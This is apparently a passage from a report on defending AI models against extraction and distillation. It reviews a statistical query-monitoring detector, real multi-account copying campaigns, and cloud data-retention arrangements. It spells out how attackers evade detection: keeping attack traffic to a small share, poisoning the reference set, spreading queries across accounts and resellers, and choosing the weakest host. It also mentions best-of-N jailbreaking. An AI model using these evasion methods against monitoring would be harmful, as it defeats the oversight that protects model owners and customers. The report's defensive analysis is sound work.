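For {0, 0.2} and {0.1, 0.3}, the similarities between the batches are 0.995, 0.956, 0.995 and 0.995, with an average of 0.985, and the squared discrepancy is

0.980 + 0.980 − 2 × 0.985 = −0.01.

The estimate of the squared discrepancy can be negative, even though the true value can't. The estimate leaves out the comparison of each embedding with itself, so for two batches from the same distribution it averages zero and is often slightly negative.

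The detector, which needs no examples of attacks, uses a kernel of this bell-shaped kind, averaged over four widths so that the result does not depend on one choice of width. For each new window, it draws 20 random batches of the same size from the reference set and uses the average squared discrepancy between the window and those batches as the score. To set the threshold, it compares 1,000 pairs of legitimate batches and takes the value that 95% of the results stay below.

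This threshold flagged only 0.3% of legitimate windows, rather than the expected 5%, probably because it comes from single comparisons. A window's score is the average of 20 comparisons, so it varies less and seldom reaches the threshold by chance. The false positive rate was 5.3% when Liu and colleagues used one comparison per window and 0.3% when they used five.

### How much attack traffic the detector notices

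Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with legitimate ones. The attackers sent medical questions, reading-comprehension questions wrapped in a template, or text made from Wikipedia. Each window had 1,500 queries, and the researchers varied the share that came from the attacker. They also adapted older detectors to use the same embeddings and windows. One of these was SEAT, a later method related to near-duplicate detection, which counts similar pairs of queries.

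| Detector | Legitimate windows flagged | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | 50% attack | All attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis score caught more of the windows with 5% attack traffic, but it also flagged one legitimate window in seven.

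Small shares of attack traffic are so hard to detect because the expected MMD score falls with the square of the share. Let D be the squared discrepancy between pure attack traffic and pure legitimate traffic. If a share ρ of a window comes from the attacker, the expected score is ρ²D. At 10%, this is a hundredth of the score for pure attack traffic, and at 5% it is one four-hundredth.

Detection rates also varied widely between the attacks behind these averages. The detector caught every window with 5% attack traffic when the attacker wrapped each question in the same template. When both the attack and the legitimate task used Wikipedia text, D was small. In the two hardest pairings, the detector caught 4.0% of windows at an attack share of 5%, and 51.3% and 60.7% at a share of 10%. An attacker can therefore still escape detection if his queries resemble normal use and make up a small share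 of the window.

Larger windows make attacks easier to detect because random variation in the score is inversely proportional to the window size. In a test on five of the pairings, windows of 100 queries revealed a 5% attack share 1.2% of the time, and windows of 1,500 revealed it 74.4% of the time. For a 10% share, the figures were 4.8% and 93.6%. The attack's contribution to the score depends on ρ², so the host needs a window about four times as large to detect half the attack share. Windows of 100 were enough to catch nearly all traffic in which at least half the queries were part of an attack, so the host can quickly detect a copier who uses an account only for the attack.

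The host can also detect more attacks by lowering the threshold. On the same five pairings, lowering it from the value that 95% of legitimate comparisons stay below to the value that 90% stay below raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%. The false positive rate rose from 0% to 1.6%. Detection also varied with the encoder. Across five encoders, detection at a 5% share ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%, and the false positive rate stayed between 0.3% and 1.7%.

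Liu and colleagues also tested two attackers who knew about the detector and chose queries that looked more like legitimate traffic. The target was a classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive. Detection at a 5% share fell from 84.0% to 70.0% for one attacker and 78.0% for the other, but stayed at 100% for shares of 10% or more. Evasion also lowered the copies' accuracy from 76.38% to about 67%. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one task and two fairly simple ways of choosing queries. An attacker could also rephrase useful queries to match normal traffic, which might lower the copy's accuracy less.

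A real service would probably see a false positive rate higher than 0.3%. In 13 of the 14 pairings, the "legitimate traffic" was text from standard research collections, such as film reviews or news items, which is more uniform than what customers type. Only the pairing with medical questions used logged conversations with a chatbot. In that pairing, the detector raised no false alarms and caught 46.7% of windows with a 5% attack share and all windows with a share of 10% or more.

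The legitimate windows were also random samples from the same pool as the reference set, but a single customer's queries are not a random sample of all customers' queries. A law firm that sends 1,500 questions about contracts differs from the average customer as much as some attackers do, and the detector would probably flag it. The host could compare each account with its own history, but new accounts have none. It could instead judge only windows that mix many accounts, but then it would not know which account to investigate after an alarm. Even when a window comes from a single account, the detector flags the whole window rather than individual queries.

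### Attacks in the reference set

The detector treats every query in the reference set as legitimate. If an attacker has been sending queries slowly for months, the set will contain some of those queries. Liu and colleagues replaced part of the reference set with attack queries, set a new threshold, and repeated the test. The table gives the share of windows that the detector flagged. These figures come from a single run, which is why the false positive rate with a clean reference set is 1.1% here rather than 0.3%.

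| Attack queries in the reference set | Legitimate windows | Windows with 5% attack | Windows with 10% attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

With 5% attack traffic in the reference set, the detector flagged most of the legitimate windows and almost none of the windows that also had 5% attack traffic. This happens because the expected score is (ρ − ε)²D, where ρ is the share of attack traffic in the window and ε is the share in the reference set. A clean window compared with a reference set that is 5% attack traffic therefore has the same expected score as a window with 5% attack traffic compared with a clean reference set. The detector flagged the two about equally often, 62.7% and 59.7% of the time. When ρ and ε are equal, the expected score is zero, so the score doesn't reveal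 the attack.

A host has to update the reference set because customers' habits change. A new product or a school term can shift legitimate traffic enough to set off alarms. But every update gives a patient attacker a chance to add queries that make later attacks look normal. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from queries the host trusts, controlling what enters later, and regularly checking the threshold against recent legitimate traffic. For instance, a host could add only queries from customers it has known for years, although attackers may take over their accounts.

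### Why past traffic may work better than training data for a language model

Liu and colleagues did not test training data as a reference, but the way the comparison works suggests that past traffic is a better choice. A language model learns mostly from documents, such as web pages, books and computer code, while its customers send questions and instructions. Even a window with no attack queries would therefore differ from a sample of the training text. The MMD responds to any difference between two distributions, so such a window would get a high score, and the additional shift caused by a few attack queries would be hard to notice.

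The comparison could even favour the attacker. Several of the extraction attacks in the study used text from Wikipedia, a common ingredient of training data, and a window full of such text might look more like the training set than a window of real customers' requests does. A general language model's training data covers almost every subject, whereas past traffic shows what people use the model for and in what proportions. An attacker is less likely to reproduce that pattern by accident.

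Past traffic is also easier to handle, because a few thousand legitimate queries are enough to fill the reference batches.

The choice is less clear for the X-ray firm, because its queries and its training data are the same kind of image. Past queries would include images of pacemakers and images from newer scanners, which the training set lacks, so using them should cause fewer false alarms. But no customer could have added anything to the training set. The firm could combine the two by starting with images it kept out of training and adding past queries it has checked.

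A cloud company or a hospital can run the MMD detector without receiving anything from the owner, and it is one of the few checks that don't use the owner's private data. However, it needs customers' past queries, or at least their embeddings. These may be as confidential as the training data, and a new service does not have any.

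## Copying campaigns spread across many accounts

An attacker can get around per-account checks by dividing queries among thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) describes three such campaigns against Claude, its family of language models, and attributes them to three Chinese AI companies. Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges (a prompt and its answer) by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 13 million by MiniMax. Anthropic says the three together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. It has not published the records behind these claims.

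### Signals of coordination

In Anthropic's approximate example of the prompts it saw, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and offer insights based on real data, with complete reasoning, instead of summaries or charts. A company building a reporting tool might send the same prompt, so checking this query alone would give no reason to flag it. According to Anthropic, hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow capability. If 300 accounts send 30,000 variations, each sends 100 on average, about as many as a small business might send after automating a weekly report.

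Repeated instructions within one account are weak evidence of copying, because most applications built on a language model put the same instructions before every request. It is more suspicious when hundreds of supposedly unrelated customers use nearly the same instructions, and when their requests concentrate on the few skills most useful for training another model. In these campaigns, those skills were mainly step-by-step reasoning, coding and the use of software tools.

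Anthropic also looked for signals in account and network data, such as related IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet). DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, which suggested to Anthropic that one operator was distributing work among them. Moonshot's coordination was harder to see because it used hundreds of accounts of different types and several routes to Claude. Anthropic says it identified the company by matching request metadata (technical details that accompany a query) to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

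The February report does not explain how Anthropic's tools combine these signals. A simple method would link any two accounts that share a payment card, an IP address or an unusual prompt template, and then judge each connected group as one customer. If account A shares a card with B, and B sends the same template as C, all three end up in one group, although A and C have nothing in common. This method would also link innocent people, such as students who share an address on a university network or employees whose company pays for their accounts with one card. The customer in Khilar's example, who benchmarks a model from ten accounts, might match on all three signals. Requiring several matches between accounts would reduce such mistakes, but would miss operators who vary their cards and addresses.

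The signals Anthropic names come from comparing queries and accounts with each other and with normal usage, not with Claude's training data. Anthropic has also built classifiers to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Building such a classifier requires examples of suspicious requests, but not Claude's training data.

The X-ray firm could use many of the same signals. Its queries are images, so it has no wording to compare, but forty "clinics" that pay with the same card and always send them within the same few minutes would be worth investigating.

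### Who can see each signal

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got around this using proxy services, which resell access through networks of fraudulent accounts. These networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and cloud companies that offer Claude. The table shows who can normally see each signal.

| Signal | Account with the owner | Account with a cloud company | Reseller with accounts at the owner |
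|---|---|---|---|
| Query text | Owner | Cloud company; owner as far as the contract allows | Owner, mixed with queries from the reseller's other customers |
| Account and payment records | Owner | Cloud company; owner as far as the contract allows | Owner sees the reseller's accounts; reseller knows its own customers |
| IP addresses, request metadata and timing | Owner | Cloud company; owner as far as the contract allows | Owner sees the reseller's connections and any metadata it passes on |
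| Reports from other companies | Owner, if they share them | Owner and cloud company, if others share them | Owner, if they share them |

When traffic comes through a cloud company, the owner can lose access to the query text, payment records and network data, depending on the cloud company's rules on query records. Each host also sees only part of the campaign. If a copier divides 300 accounts equally among the owner and two cloud companies, each sees 100 accounts and can't tell whether a card used on its service also paid for accounts on another.

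When someone sends queries through a reseller's accounts, the owner can read the queries but can't see who wrote them. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying traffic with unrelated requests. Payment details and IP addresses lead to the reseller, and a method that links accounts may group a copier with someone asking for homework help. Some identifying details evidently still reached the owner, since Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers.

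The NSA, CISA and FBI describe similar routes in a September 2026 advisory about large-scale distillation of American models by Chinese AI companies. They say some traffic passes through aggregators, services that give access to several companies' models and automatically obscure details about their users. They also say the copiers have software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. The agencies recommend watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and accounts with the throughput of a large enterprise. These checks need only account records and usage counts, so a host could run them without reading any queries.

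### Smaller accounts and borrowed customers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes distillation by seven Chinese companies since the February report. It attributes the largest campaign, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba, and more than 23 million exchanges over the same months to Moonshot. It also attributes over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, and over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July to Zhipu (Z.ai).

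Later that month, OpenAI reported a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning that its models produce before they answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. On the two busiest days, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern, according to company figures in the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users.

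The amount of traffic per account varied enormously.

| Campaign | Period | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI | 2 days | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 2 |

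(The last column is a rough average, and the row for OpenAI counts only requests with the extraction pattern.)

A limit on daily use might have exposed many of the accounts at Alibaba's peak. The volumes in the other rows are typical of an ordinary customer. The Moonshot accounts averaged 56 requests each in ten days, far too few for a statistical test that needs a window of 1,500 queries from one account.

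The queries' content was also ordinary, according to Anthropic, because it came from real customers. Moonshot forwarded requests meant for its own model, Kimi, to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Khilar warned about this kind of relaying. Comparing the queries with past traffic would reveal little unless Moonshot added its own instructions, but the accounts and their connections would still be suspicious.

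Inspecting relayed queries also exposes the private data of people who have never dealt with the owner. Anthropic says the requests from Moonshot's customers included surveillance camera footage of one person and working passwords or keys belonging to Chinese companies. These customers thought they were using Kimi and had no way of knowing that Anthropic could read what they sent.

Some companies obtained answers without sending the queries themselves. According to Anthropic, SenseTime's training material included conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. Intermediaries had recorded these conversations while ordinary people used Claude through their services. Anthropic also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, probably to collect such conversations. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over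 sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes bought conversations as harder to stop than direct attacks. The model's owner may be able to identify the reseller by its accounts, but the queries come from people who are not copying anything, and the buyer doesn't appear in the owner's records.

### Sharing indicators

The same operators use several services, so companies can learn from each other's records. Anthropic said in February that industry partners had seen the same actors on their platforms, and that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. An indicator might be an IP address, a payment pattern or a prompt template. Companies can exchange these without revealing training data and, in most cases, without sharing customers' complete queries.

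Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The exchange was still limited because the companies were unsure how much US antitrust rules allowed them to share with competitors. By September, OpenAI was sharing its findings with the Forum and government channels, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. It had also worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts whose traffic passed through their services. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends going further by correlating activity across model owners, cloud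 platforms and aggregators.

Anthropic's description of the Alibaba campaign suggests that shared indicators are more useful when they identify a proxy network rather than a single account. Alibaba's first pool had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used household internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool, so a list of the banned accounts would have been out of date almost immediately. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a company that recognised the network could have found traffic from all three copiers.

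### How far to trust the claims

The companies that report these attacks have an interest in the subject because they compete with the firms they accuse. Anthropic also uses the findings in its February report to argue for US restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic says it published the report to make the evidence available, but the report contains no logs or account records that others could use to check the attributions. It also doesn't give the number of legitimate customers that the detection tools flagged by mistake.

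OpenAI was more cautious about the July campaign. It attributed a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether all the operators belonged to the same group. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company offered no hard evidence for the connection to Moonshot. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot had denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Just Security, a law and policy publication, reports that OpenAI had told a US House committee earlier, in February, that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google has also reported an increase in attempts to extract its models. Hindustan Times noted in April that none of the three American companies had shown how much of China's progress depends on copying.

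The government advisory supports the accusations, but some of its dates don't fit. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

Anthropic's claims of success are also difficult to verify. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic claims a false positive rate below 0.1% and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. Z.ai, which Anthropic named as one of the copiers, did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

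The reduction can't be credited to monitoring alone. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, Anthropic also restricted how customers can reuse Claude's hidden reasoning while it introduced new classifiers and blocked networks of accounts faster. Anthropic measured the reduction itself, without an independent audit. Its measurements cover reasoning extracted on its own platform, so they would presumably miss campaigns that Anthropic failed to recognise and conversations that a reseller recorded.

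A fall in copying at one company doesn't mean there is less copying overall. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's restrictions pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI's flagship model. Nobody has published server logs or account records that would confirm it.

The best outside evidence so far is a November investigation, described in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in which Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The documents show Chinese companies and universities using answers from American models to train their own, and Beijing encouraging distillation in general. This makes the accusations more plausible, but training on another model's answers is also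 common elsewhere and is not in itself illegal. Chinese officials told their US counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

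## What the owner sees when a cloud company runs the model

Some of the copying campaigns against Claude ran partly through cloud companies, where the owner sees only what the cloud company's rules allow. Those rules changed twice in 2026 on Amazon Bedrock, the service through which the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other owners. Because AWS is the host, a bank that uses Claude on Bedrock has its account with AWS, not with Anthropic.

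### Bedrock's original design

According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps a separate account for each model owner in every region where it offers Bedrock. When an owner delivers a model, the Bedrock team copies the owner's software into that account and runs the model there. The owner can't access the account, so it can't see the logs or the customers' prompts and answers.

AWS ran its own checks for misuse, which its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described in early June 2026 as fully automated. Classifiers assigned prompts and answers a type of harm and a level of confidence, and AWS used the results to look for violations and recurring behaviour. It could email a customer to ask about a possible violation, and suspend customers who did not reply or would not comply. AWS said it stored no prompts or answers and no employee read them. It also said it might share "classifier metrics"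 with model owners.

AWS did not say what these metrics contained. Suppose it told an owner that its classifiers had flagged 400 of two million requests as inciting violence. The owner would know roughly how common the problem was, but not what the customers wrote. Unless AWS broke the figure down by account, the owner also couldn't tell whether the requests came from one customer or 400. The metrics would probably reveal little about copying, because classifiers for harmful content aren't designed to flag a request for a data analysis with complete reasoning.

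### Which checks each side could run

The owner could run almost no checks on live Bedrock traffic, so it had to prepare beforehand. It could recommend a detector and a threshold to AWS. Because AWS copies the owner's software, the owner could in principle build a detector into that software, as Atrey and colleagues did with SODA. AWS would still have to pass on the alerts. The owner could also study attacks on its own service and give AWS indicators of those attacks.

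AWS had the queries, the answers, the account records and a copy of the weights, so it could score each query using only the model and look for accounts that shared payment cards or IP addresses. It needed a summary from the owner to compare queries with the training data.

AWS stored no queries, so it could not run most of the stateful checks, such as PRADA and the MMD detector. It could follow an account's classifier results over time, but it could not go back and compare the account's queries. The design protected customers' privacy from both companies, but it also meant that neither company could see an attack that was visible only in the text of many queries.

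If the X-ray firm placed its model with a cloud company on these terms, classifiers for violent or hateful content would not help it. The firm would have to either rely on checks that use only the model, or supply class means or an autoencoder and accept the risks to patients in small classes.

In August 2026, AWS extended its Cost Anomaly Detection service to other companies' models on Bedrock, so customers now get an alert when their spending on Claude is unusual (AWS, 2026). The check doesn't need the text of queries. It could expose a thief who runs up a large bill with a stolen key, but not one who stays within the customer's normal spending. Because the alert goes to the customer, it doesn't help the owner when the customer is the attacker.

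### The 30-day rule of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, and only a small group of vetted customers could use Mythos. AWS told customers in its launch post that to use Fable, they had to accept a setting called `provider_data_share`, which let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. Anthropic required 30 days of retention and human review. AWS warned in the post that this data would leave its "data and security boundary". The same requirement applied to Mythos, and Anthropic intended to apply it to future models of similar capability. Earlier models kept their old terms.

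Even then, Anthropic did not see every answer. Fable declined harmful requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to the June version of AWS's *Data retention*, the answers from Opus followed the older model's rules, so AWS did not share them with Anthropic. Anthropic could presumably still see the requests.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule exists because some attacks become visible only across several requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Other examples are espionage by states and campaigns to extort money with stolen data. Many of Anthropic's business customers had *zero data retention*, an agreement that prompts and outputs are not stored after the request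 is answered. Under that agreement, a classifier can check each variation as it arrives, but nobody can later see that there were hundreds of them. Anthropic later added stolen passwords and keys as a reason, since the thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time.

Research on stateful detection supports this argument, since the MMD detector needed large windows to detect small shares of attack traffic. The compact descriptions used in near-duplicate detection might be enough to catch best-of-N attacks without the full text, but someone deciding whether a series of requests is part of an espionage campaign will probably need to read the requests themselves.

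Anthropic has not shown why the storage period should be 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company argues only for storing data for "a meaningful period of time". A patient attacker can spread requests over more than 30 days. At five a day, 300 variations take 60 days, and a 30-day record never contains more than 150 of them. Storing data for longer would catch more such attackers, but would also expose more of every honest customer's text.

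By default, no Anthropic staff could read the recorded conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law required otherwise. It could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Anthropic also said that it would not train its models on the data.

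### Objections to the rule

Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had acknowledged the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI still offers zero data retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models.

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, wrote the most detailed criticism, which Securosis published. He argued that companies had chosen Bedrock because it stood between them and the model owners, and that without this neutrality Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features. The rule made Anthropic a *sub-processor*, another company that handles personal data on the customer's behalf. Customers therefore had to amend contracts, update their records of who processes which data, and check that they still had a legal basis for each use.

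Hospitals had a similar problem, because US law requires them to sign a special agreement with any company that handles patient data for them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quotes a customer who had such an agreement with AWS and asked whether Anthropic would offer one for Bedrock. A German customer called the data-sharing rule a deal breaker. Even Microsoft, which sells access to Claude, limited its employees' use of Fable while its lawyers studied the rule.

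Farris also worried that US authorities could demand the data under the CLOUD Act, which covers data held by American companies. This objection is weaker because AWS is also American, so the act already applied to it. The rule did add a second company that could receive such a demand.

AWS and Anthropic also described the data's location differently. AWS said the data left its boundary, while Anthropic said data retained through Bedrock stayed in AWS. Farris suggested both statements could be true if the data stayed in AWS's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there.

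Farris also criticised the launch. AWS introduced the setting with the models, so customers' security teams had no time to prepare. Anyone with a suitable key could turn on sharing for a whole account with one command. AWS logged one version of the command under a different source from the rest of Bedrock, so existing alarms could miss it. A policy existed to block the setting throughout an organisation, but Farris says AWS had not published it when it announced the models. AWS later advised customers to keep Fable in a separate project from their other work.

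The first release lasted three days. On 12 June, AWS reported that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models, citing a US export control directive. When Fable returned to Bedrock in early July, Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026) found that the model still required `provider_data_share`.

### How Amazon took over the record

ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, found that AWS's service terms of 20 August required users of certain Anthropic models to consent to the transfer of their content to Anthropic. AWS removed that clause in the version of 1 September. In a post announcing Claude Fable 5.1 that day, AWS gave the new requirement, a setting called `aws_review`. AWS now keeps the prompts and answers, its own staff carry out any human review, and Anthropic receives none of the content.

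AWS's post does not explain the switch, but Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published the same day, suggests a reason. Regulated companies generally accepted the case for keeping a record, but adding another data vendor meant notifying all their customers and updating contracts. Companies on Bedrock already had AWS as a vendor, so having AWS keep the record avoids most of that work.

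Help Net Security reports that customers objected to the reviewer rather than to review itself, because rules limit who may see privileged legal material or reports on drug safety. The same objection applies to Amazon's staff, who are also outsiders. Anthropic plans to address this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let customers store the record and review the alerts themselves. Until it is ready, or until the end of 2026 at the latest, eligible customers have zero data retention on Bedrock for their internal use. During that time, nobody can search those queries afterward for the attacks that Anthropic gave as the reason for the rule, even though these customers include large banks whose stolen keys would be valuable.

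By early November, AWS was keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and searching it automatically for abuse. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, it kept only traffic that a classifier had flagged. Keeping only flagged traffic exposes far less of what honest customers write, but it makes campaigns of ordinary-looking queries hard to find, because the classifier doesn't flag those queries and so AWS doesn't keep them.

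AWS's documents differ on how much its staff may read. The abuse detection page limits human review of Fable traffic to what a classifier has flagged. A later copy of the retention page, from 23 November, says AWS may review any request. A law firm deciding whether to send client documents should plan for the broader wording.

Anthropic now has about as little access to Bedrock traffic as it had before June. It may have even less, because the newer page on abuse detection no longer mentions sharing classifier metrics with owners. If AWS finds a copying campaign, Anthropic depends on AWS to report it. It is also unclear from the documents whether AWS uses Anthropic's classifiers or only its own. This could affect detection considerably, since Anthropic has seen far more attempts to extract Claude's reasoning than AWS has.

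### How the retention settings work

The November copy of AWS's *Data retention* ranks the settings from strictest to most permissive:

`none` < `default` < `aws_review` < `provider_data_share`.

With `none`, AWS stores nothing. With `default`, AWS follows the model's own policy and may keep data to prevent abuse, but the owner doesn't receive it. With `aws_review`, AWS staff may also read the data if the model's owner requires human review. AWS still accepts `provider_data_share` so that customers who chose it in June don't have to change anything, but treats it like `aws_review`. AWS says it does not share content with owners today.

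Each model has a minimum setting, and AWS blocks requests from customers whose setting is stricter. A customer can choose a setting for a single project or for its whole account in a region. AWS uses the project's setting if there is one, otherwise the account's, and if neither exists, the model's default.

Suppose a hospital group sets its account to `none`, leaves its patient records project without a setting, and gives its software project `aws_review`.

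| Project | Setting that applies | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | `none` | Works; AWS keeps nothing | Blocked |
| Software | `aws_review` | Works; AWS keeps nothing | Works; AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days |

The software project's permissive setting does not affect Opus 4.8, because that model does not require retention. The group could also allow only `none` throughout the organisation, which would stop its programmers from using Fable. If it instead allowed AWS to keep data but forbade human review, Fable would still be unavailable, because its minimum setting is `aws_review`.

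Bedrock offers projects only on the newer of its two connection points, so a customer who uses the older one must change the setting for the whole account in that region. If the customer lets AWS send requests to other regions, AWS stores the record wherever it processes the request, which matters to a company that has promised to keep data in one country.

The blocking prevents accidental disclosure but also limits monitoring. A customer with strict confidentiality rules must use an older model, obtain an exception or accept that its traffic is recorded. AWS decides on exceptions with Anthropic, the model's owner, for each account and model, so Anthropic still influences whose traffic goes unrecorded, although it can't read the traffic.

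### Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

Google's arrangement resembles the current one on Bedrock. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, prompts and responses for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are kept for up to 30 days, and Google uses its own monitoring systems to enforce Anthropic's terms. To use Fable, a customer must accept an Advanced AI Safety Addendum once for each project. Administrators can withhold permission to accept it, which works much like AWS's organisation-wide policy. For other companies' models, Google Cloud turns off prompt logging by default.

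Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud, but Anthropic may still be able to read it. The company made the same claim about Bedrock in June, when AWS was telling customers that it would share their data with Anthropic.

On Microsoft Foundry, the owner runs the model. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* says that Claude runs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, but that Anthropic operates it and is the data processor. Microsoft also names Anthropic as the processor. Customers can normally choose zero data retention, and Microsoft says that Anthropic then keeps no prompts or answers after the request. To use Fable, a customer with zero data retention must create a separate Azure subscription that allows retention.

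Foundry also divides the evidence between Microsoft and Anthropic. According to Microsoft documentation cited in *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026), a question on Microsoft's support forum, Microsoft manages identity and billing. Anthropic can compare the text of queries from different accounts, but it may therefore need Microsoft's help to find out whether forty accounts share a payment card. On Bedrock, AWS has both the query text and the billing information.

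AWS customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic's own service sold through Amazon. The table compares all four options for Fable 5, leaving out customers with an exception.

| Service | Who stores the queries | Who reviews them | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS's automated checks and staff | AWS, which can suspend access |
| Google Cloud | Google | Google's monitoring systems | Google, which controls quotas |
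| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic's automated checks and approved staff | Anthropic, which runs the model; Microsoft, which manages identity and billing |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic's automated checks and approved staff | Anthropic, which runs the service |

(For the last two services, the final column is an inference from who operates them.)

Two AWS customers can thus send the same prompt to the same model, and Anthropic will have a record of only one of the two queries. A copier can choose which service to use, and he has a reason to choose Bedrock if he thinks Anthropic's detectors are better than Amazon's at recognising distillation.

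## Automated checks that do not show the owner the queries

After Amazon took over the record of Claude queries on Bedrock, somebody outside the customer's company still kept the prompts and could read some of them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system without that outside reader. A program searches the stored queries for attacks, and the customer investigates what it finds. The owner learns little more than that the program found something.

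### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026. With EFS, the service that runs Claude sends each prompt and answer to the customer's own cloud storage, then deletes its temporary copy. Metz reports that customers must keep this record for 30 days, the same length of time Anthropic previously kept it. The customer encrypts the record with its own keys, decides who may open it, and logs each access.

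Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service runs Anthropic software that does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. It isn't clear whether 15 minutes is the length of a scan or the time between scans. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), Amazon and Google operate the safeguards on their own services, and the data stays in their environments. A Bedrock customer with EFS therefore gets Anthropic's detector without sending Anthropic any text. Anthropic presumably runs the scans itself on its own service, the Claude Platform.

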